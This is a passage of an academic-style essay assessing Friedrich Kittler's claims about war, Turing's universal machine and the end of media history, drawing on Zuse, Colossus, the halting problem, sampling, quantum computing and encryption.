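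Zuse was less of a civilian than the joke suggests. Goldstrasz and Pantle rely on his autobiography and describe his official support as meagre. But in interviews that Copeland and Sommaruga use, Zuse said the German Institute for Aeronautical Research paid for the Z3. Estimates of the institute's total support range from 50,000 to more than 250,000 Reichsmarks, while the Z3 cost about 20,000. Zuse also got out of the army because the same aircraft company wanted him as a statistician.

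Zuse had the idea and began building without the war, but his first working machine had military backing. This still counts against Kittler's claim that the computer needed a war, though less strongly than Goldstrasz and Pantle think. Zuse is also a better example of the programmable computer than of the universal machine. The Z3 could not choose between instructions based on an earlier result, and Copeland and Sommaruga find no evidence that Zuse arrived at Turing's concept of universality.

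### The Z4 and the V2

Kittler included Zuse in his account of war and computing, but wrongly claimed in *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* that Zuse's next machine, the Z4, had a part in the design of the V2 rocket at Mittelbau-Dora, a concentration camp whose prisoners built rockets in underground tunnels. The Z4 never went to the tunnels. Thorsten Ries, in a review of *Operation Valhalla*, a 2021 collection of Kittler's writings on war, notes that Winthrop-Young's introduction corrects the claim. Winthrop-Young traces the error to Hodges's 1983 biography of Turing, which Hodges later acknowledged was mistaken on this point.

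What happened is close enough to Kittler's version to explain the confusion. Zuse took the unfinished Z4 from Berlin to Göttingen early in 1945. According to Copeland and Sommaruga, the Air Ministry then ordered him to move it into the tunnels. He went to look, saw thousands of prisoners working as slaves in "horrible conditions", and refused. He took the machine to Bavaria instead, in a convoy with the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, and hid it under hay in a barn. The dates alone rule out Kittler's version, since German forces had been firing V2s for months before the Z4 first ran.

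Ries accepts the correction but thinks it makes Kittler's mistake look more serious than it was. In his view, Zuse's work depended partly on military money and served military interests even though the Z4 did not. He points out that Zuse worked on guided bombs, that the Z3 was of interest for calculating how aircraft wings vibrate, and that the authorities assigned foreign forced labourers to Zuse's team while it was building the Z4. Ries also warns that Zuse's autobiography, which Winthrop-Young uses against Kittler, is unreliable. Ries's assessment seems fair, because Kittler was wrong about the machine but had some reason to connect its inventor with the war.

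Winthrop-Young's more serious charge is that Kittler wrote about the rockets of Mittelbau-Dora but almost entirely passed over the people who died making them, and did not deal with the technical organisation of the murder of the European Jews. Ries agrees that this is a disturbing blind spot. *Anders Engberg-Pedersen reviews Operation Valhalla* notes one partial exception, a 1999 lecture in which Kittler brings victims into view by defining war as the production of "various manners of death" by weapons and technologies. The charge is also relevant to Kittler's history of media, because a theory of war as a contest between machines explains little about the killing of people who had no machines to fight with.

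### What the war sped up

A weaker version of Kittler's claim, that the war made fast electronic computing arrive sooner, is much easier to defend. Between 1939 and 1942, the American physicist John Atanasoff built an electronic machine with about 300 valves, but it never worked satisfactorily. Colossus had more than five times as many and ran day and night from February 1944. By April 1945, Bletchley Park had ten Colossus machines. It is hard to see who would have paid for even one such machine so early without the war.

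The war also brought together people who could combine electronics with Turing's idea. Max Newman, Turing's former lecturer, ran the section that used Colossus. According to *Colossus Origins and Originators*, both Colossus and Turing's 1936 paper inspired him to set up a computer project at Manchester after the war. Turing began to design a computer in 1945. Newman wrote in his obituary of Turing that "many circumstances combined" at the end of the war to turn Turing towards the new computing machines (quoted in Randell 2023).

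But the war also slowed the spread of what these people had learned. The British government kept Colossus secret until the 1970s. Copeland, whom Haigh and Priestley quote, speculates that the internet might have arrived a decade or more earlier if the machines had gone to a research centre after the war. That is hard to believe, since faster computers alone would not have produced a network. Still, Newman went to Manchester knowing that large electronic machines could be reliable, but he could not publish the evidence.

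## Turing's machine as the end of writing and of media history

Kittler's largest claim does not depend on whether war produced the computer. He thinks the universal machine ends the history of media, because it can do everything that earlier media did and no later machine can do more. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A universal machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure on discrete symbols.
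2. Machines can turn sound and images into discrete symbols.
3. A medium does only three things with data: it stores, transmits and processes them.
4. No machine can compute anything that a universal machine cannot.
5. So the computer absorbs all earlier media, and no later medium can surpass it.

Kittler states the premise about the three tasks in the typewriter chapter. *Franz Kafka’s “Das Urteil” (1913) as Media History* (2025), an article that applies his theory to a Kafka story, quotes him as calling storage, transfer and calculation the "three functions necessary and sufficient for media".

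Heilmann and Schröter compare the conclusion to Hegel's dialectic, in which a later stage both cancels and preserves an earlier one. Film survives on a computer, but as one kind of data among others. The gramophone, film and the typewriter had divided up the work that writing once did alone, and the computer puts it back together.

### What a computer can and cannot compute

The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules, given unlimited time and paper. The thesis is not a theorem, although Kittler calls it "Turing's proof" in *There is No Software*. Nobody can prove that an exact definition matches an informal idea like "following fixed rules". But the evidence for the thesis is very strong. Church, Turing and Post started from different definitions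 that turned out to cover the same functions, and nobody has found a counterexample.

Some well-defined questions have answers that no Turing machine can compute. The best-known example is the halting problem, the task of writing one program that can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Running the program and waiting is not enough, because a program that has not stopped yet might still stop later.

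Suppose someone had written such a program, called H. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and asks H whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H answers yes, D runs for ever. If H answers no, D stops. Now the programmer gives D its own text. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs for ever, and if H predicts that D will run for ever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. (Turing's 1936 paper proved a closely related result about machines that print digits for ever. Later logicians gave the problem its present form.)

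Kittler ran into this limit when he looked for a measure of originality. Charles Bennett of IBM had proposed "logical depth", which values a message by the work its originator did that its receiver need not repeat. A table of the moon's positions, for example, saves its readers a great deal of calculation. Kittler thought logical depth could replace vague ideas of authorship and copyright, except that no program can compute it.

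The halting problem does not directly damage Kittler's argument, since a gramophone could not solve it either, but it is an example of what a more powerful machine could solve. The Church–Turing thesis is about people following rules, so it does not exclude a physical device that works differently. To exclude such a device, Kittler needs the stronger claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever any physical process can. In *There is No Software*, he describes this claim as "tantamount to declaring nature itself a universal Turing machine", and he does not believe it.

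### Turning sound and images into numbers

A digital recorder measures the signal from a microphone at regular intervals and rounds each measurement to one of a fixed set of values. A compact disc holds 44,100 measurements a second for each of two channels, and each measurement has one of 65,536 values. A minute of music therefore takes up about 85 million binary digits, or bits. These numbers record even the noise that, according to Kittler, no alphabet could write down.

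In the typewriter chapter, Kittler contrasts the "seeming continuity" of film with the "real continuity" of recorded sound, and says that bits turn both of them into letters and then into numbers. Film already consisted of separate stills, whereas the groove of a record is an unbroken wave.

Measuring a wave at intervals seems bound to lose whatever happens between two measurements. Surprisingly, it need not. According to the sampling theorem, usually credited to Harry Nyquist and to Shannon, if a signal contains no frequencies of B or above, then measuring it at least 2B times a second determines it completely. If f is the number of measurements a second and x(n/f) is the nth measurement, then the signal at any time t is:

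x(t) = Σ x(n/f) · sinc(ft − n), where sinc(u) = sin(πu)/(πu)

The sum runs over all whole numbers n. Each measurement contributes a ripple that has its full height at the time of that measurement and is zero at the times of all the others. The ripples add up to the original wave.

The theorem has strict conditions. A tone of 30,000 hertz, measured 44,100 times a second, can give exactly the same numbers as a tone of 14,100 hertz, so the recorder has to filter out high frequencies first. Few people can hear anything above 20,000 hertz, so listeners lose little. The theorem also assumes exact measurements that go on for ever, but real recorders eventually stop, and they round their measurements, which adds a faint noise. Images are harder because a perfectly sharp edge contains frequencies with no upper limit, so no grid of dots captures it exactly. Engineers can only make the grid finer until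 people can't see the difference.

But records hiss and film has grain. The computer only has to match the older media, not nature, and it can do this.

Kittler's own doubts about digitisation concern modelling the physical world, a more ambitious task than recording it. He quotes the physicist Brosl Hasslacher, who warned in discussing such models that a computer replaces a continuous problem with a "discrete and synthetic microworld image" of it. Small errors in these models can grow. If an error doubles at every step, an initial error of one part in 65,536 becomes as large as the whole range after 16 steps. A recording does not have this problem, because the recorder measures each value afresh. So the computer could take over the gramophone's function even if it could never accurately simulate the weather.

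### What "the end" means

When Kittler says in *There is No Software* that "we do not write anymore", he means that, although people still write, texts now exist mainly in transistor cells too small to see, inside chips that can "read and write by themselves". A typewriter needed someone to press the keys and someone to read the page. A computer can do without either, so writing is no longer something that only people do. Writing is also no longer a separate medium, because the same cells hold music and pictures.

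Kittler suggests that the last historical act of writing may have taken place in the early 1970s, when Intel engineers drew the layout of their first microprocessor, with its two thousand transistors, on some dozen square metres of blueprint paper. Machines then shrank the drawing onto silicon. The next chips were too complex for people to draw, so engineers designed them using existing computers. Heilmann and Schröter quote a 1989 essay in which Kittler says that computers have taken over their own reproduction.

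The story shows that engineers stopped drawing circuits by hand, but chip designers still write, because they now describe their circuits in special programming languages. Kittler makes a better point when he says that "we simply do not know what our writing does". Someone who typed WP to start the word processor WordPerfect set off several layers of programs, each hiding the one below. Most users don't know what these programs do, but they still write.

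Kittler's claim that media history ends with Turing's machine is harder to defend. Two machines that can compute the same things may still differ enormously in speed and cost. Turing's universal machine has to search its tape for a rule at every step, so although it could in principle compute every frame of a film, the first scene alone would take longer than a human lifetime. A computer also needs a camera, a screen and a loudspeaker, whose work is not computation. People also use media differently. A novel and its audiobook may be stored as bits on the same phone, but people read one and listen to the other, often while doing something else. Kittler's three functions leave all of this out. Turing found a limit on what any medium can calculate, but most of the history of media is about other things.

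Kittler also described a second ending, which does not fit well with the first. Heilmann and Schröter quote another essay, in which he says that the history of communication technologies will be complete when circuits cannot physically get any smaller or faster. That physical limit was still in the future when he wrote, whereas Turing had described the limits of computation in 1936.

### Kittler changes his mind

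In his 1998 essay on information warfare, Kittler criticised forecasters for assuming that the universal Turing machine was "the end of all history". He wrote that the one certain thing about nature is that it is not a Turing machine. Since nature exists, he argued, other programmable machines may be possible, and history need not end with digital ones.

This does not follow. A Turing machine may be able to calculate how a waterfall flows, as accurately as anyone likes, even though the waterfall is not itself a Turing machine. Kittler would need an example of a natural process that no Turing machine can calculate, and engineers would then have to learn to control that process.

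*There is No Software* contains a more careful version of the idea. In nature, every element can affect every other, so a thousand elements have up to a million interactions. Chip designers isolate transistors from one another to keep the machine programmable, which gives up most of these interactions. Kittler imagined hardware that would use them, and he called such machines non-programmable. He argued that they could keep up with complex natural systems, not that they could compute something new.

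Kittler later placed his hopes in quantum computers. According to Heilmann and Schröter, he said in a 1999 lecture that theorists had already proved quantum computers could solve very complex problems in far fewer steps than silicon circuits. In an interview published in 2007, he went further, saying that "Turing has turned out not to be the technical end of history". In *Towards an Ontology of Media*, Kittler (2009) still described binary numbers as a universal medium for writing, images and sound. But he ended by imagining computers based on "tiny quantum states", and said that if such computers arrived, he or his successors would withdraw the paper.

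He conceded too much, because quantum computers can solve some problems in fewer steps but compute no function that a Turing machine cannot. The basic unit of a quantum computer is the qubit, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. It takes 2ⁿ numbers to describe n qubits, and each operation changes these numbers by ordinary arithmetic, so a Turing machine can work out the probability of every possible result. It has to keep track of about 10¹⁵ numbers for 50 qubits and about 10⁹⁰ for 300, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The calculation quickly becomes hopeless in practice, though it remains possible in principle.

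Kittler announced the end of history on the basis of what machines can compute, but took it back on the basis of how much time or how many steps they need. Turing described the limit of what machines can compute in 1936, and quantum computers do not change it. They can make computation faster, but so did the transistor and every faster algorithm, so by that measure Turing's machine was never the end of history.

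### People as the subjects of machines

Kittler thinks people lose their special position along with writing. O'Gorman quotes his claim that humanity "could not have invented information machines" and is instead their subject. The claim rests partly on Lacan, who saw language as a system of signs that follows its own rules, whatever a speaker intends. Computers also combine signs according to rules, so Kittler concludes that people and computers are "both run by programs".

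Kittler finds support in the test that Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. "In the Turing game, Man coincides with his simulation," he writes. But the judge sees only typed text, so even if the text does not distinguish the person from the machine, something else might.

Kittler also argues that theories of the mind follow the machines of their time. As O'Gorman retells it, Freud, who knew the phonograph and the telephone, separated memory from consciousness much as those machines separate storage from transmission. Lacan, who knew about computers, added computation. This is quite plausible as a history of ideas, but people can model themselves on machines that other people invented.

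The claim about invention makes more sense as a claim about escalation, since engineers usually respond to existing machines. Heilmann and Schröter give Kittler's example of television, which used 50 pictures a second in Europe and 60 in North America. Engineers chose these rates to match the frequency of the local electricity supply and avoid interference, not because eyesight differed between the continents. But the interference mattered only because viewers would have seen or heard it, so human senses were still part of the explanation.

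In the book's preface, Kittler describes data disappearing into black boxes that, "as artificial intelligences, are bidding us farewell". *Franz Kafka's "Das Urteil" (1913) as Media History* takes this to mean that artificial intelligence is mostly indifferent to people, not a rival that will beat them at writing or composing. The article compares this to the end of Kafka's story, where the son drops from a bridge while endless traffic continues above him.

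*Vector Theory* (2026), a blog post, argues that language models have left behind the symbolic computing that Kittler described. In the chips he wrote about, voltages stood for discrete states that someone could in theory read. A language model works with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, contain no hidden text, and according to the post "there is nothing to read".

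The post is right that a single weight does not stand for a word as a typewriter key stands for a letter. But the chip still stores each weight as a finite row of bits and multiplies it using the same logic as before, so a Turing machine could do the calculation. Language models also take in and produce tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list that is in effect a very large keyboard. They are therefore still within the limits that Turing described, and they are better evidence than Intel's blueprints that writing is no longer exclusively human.

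### Escalation without war

On page 352 of the German edition, Kittler says that war is the beginning and end of all artificial intelligences. Heilmann and Schröter accept his model of escalation but reject this conclusion. They point to machine learning, which has boomed since about 2016. Computers and networks had produced more data than people could handle. This made machine learning necessary, and the same data made it possible, because its programs learn from large numbers of examples. One medium had created the problem that the next one addressed, without a war.

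This explanation is better than Kittler's, but it changes his theory. The flood of data was a problem because people had too little time to deal with it, and Kittler had said that new media do not answer human needs.

Heilmann and Schröter's other example is encryption, where war clearly did play a part. Online banking now relies on it too. Some common methods work because multiplying two prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. Multiplying 101 by 113 gives 11,413, but finding the two primes from 11,413 takes some searching, and with numbers hundreds of digits long the search is far beyond ordinary computers. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find the primes much faster. The possibility of such a machine was enough to start a new round of competition between code makers and code breakers.

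One response to the threat from quantum computers was quantum cryptography, which uses special hardware to reveal whether anyone is listening in on a channel. The other was post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but replaces the threatened methods with new ones that should resist a quantum computer. In August 2024, after Heilmann and Schröter wrote, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology finalised its first post-quantum standards.

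Heilmann and Schröter point out that the new methods are software, whereas Kittler usually describes one piece of hardware replacing another. They think manufacturers will probably build special chips to speed up the new methods, which run more slowly.
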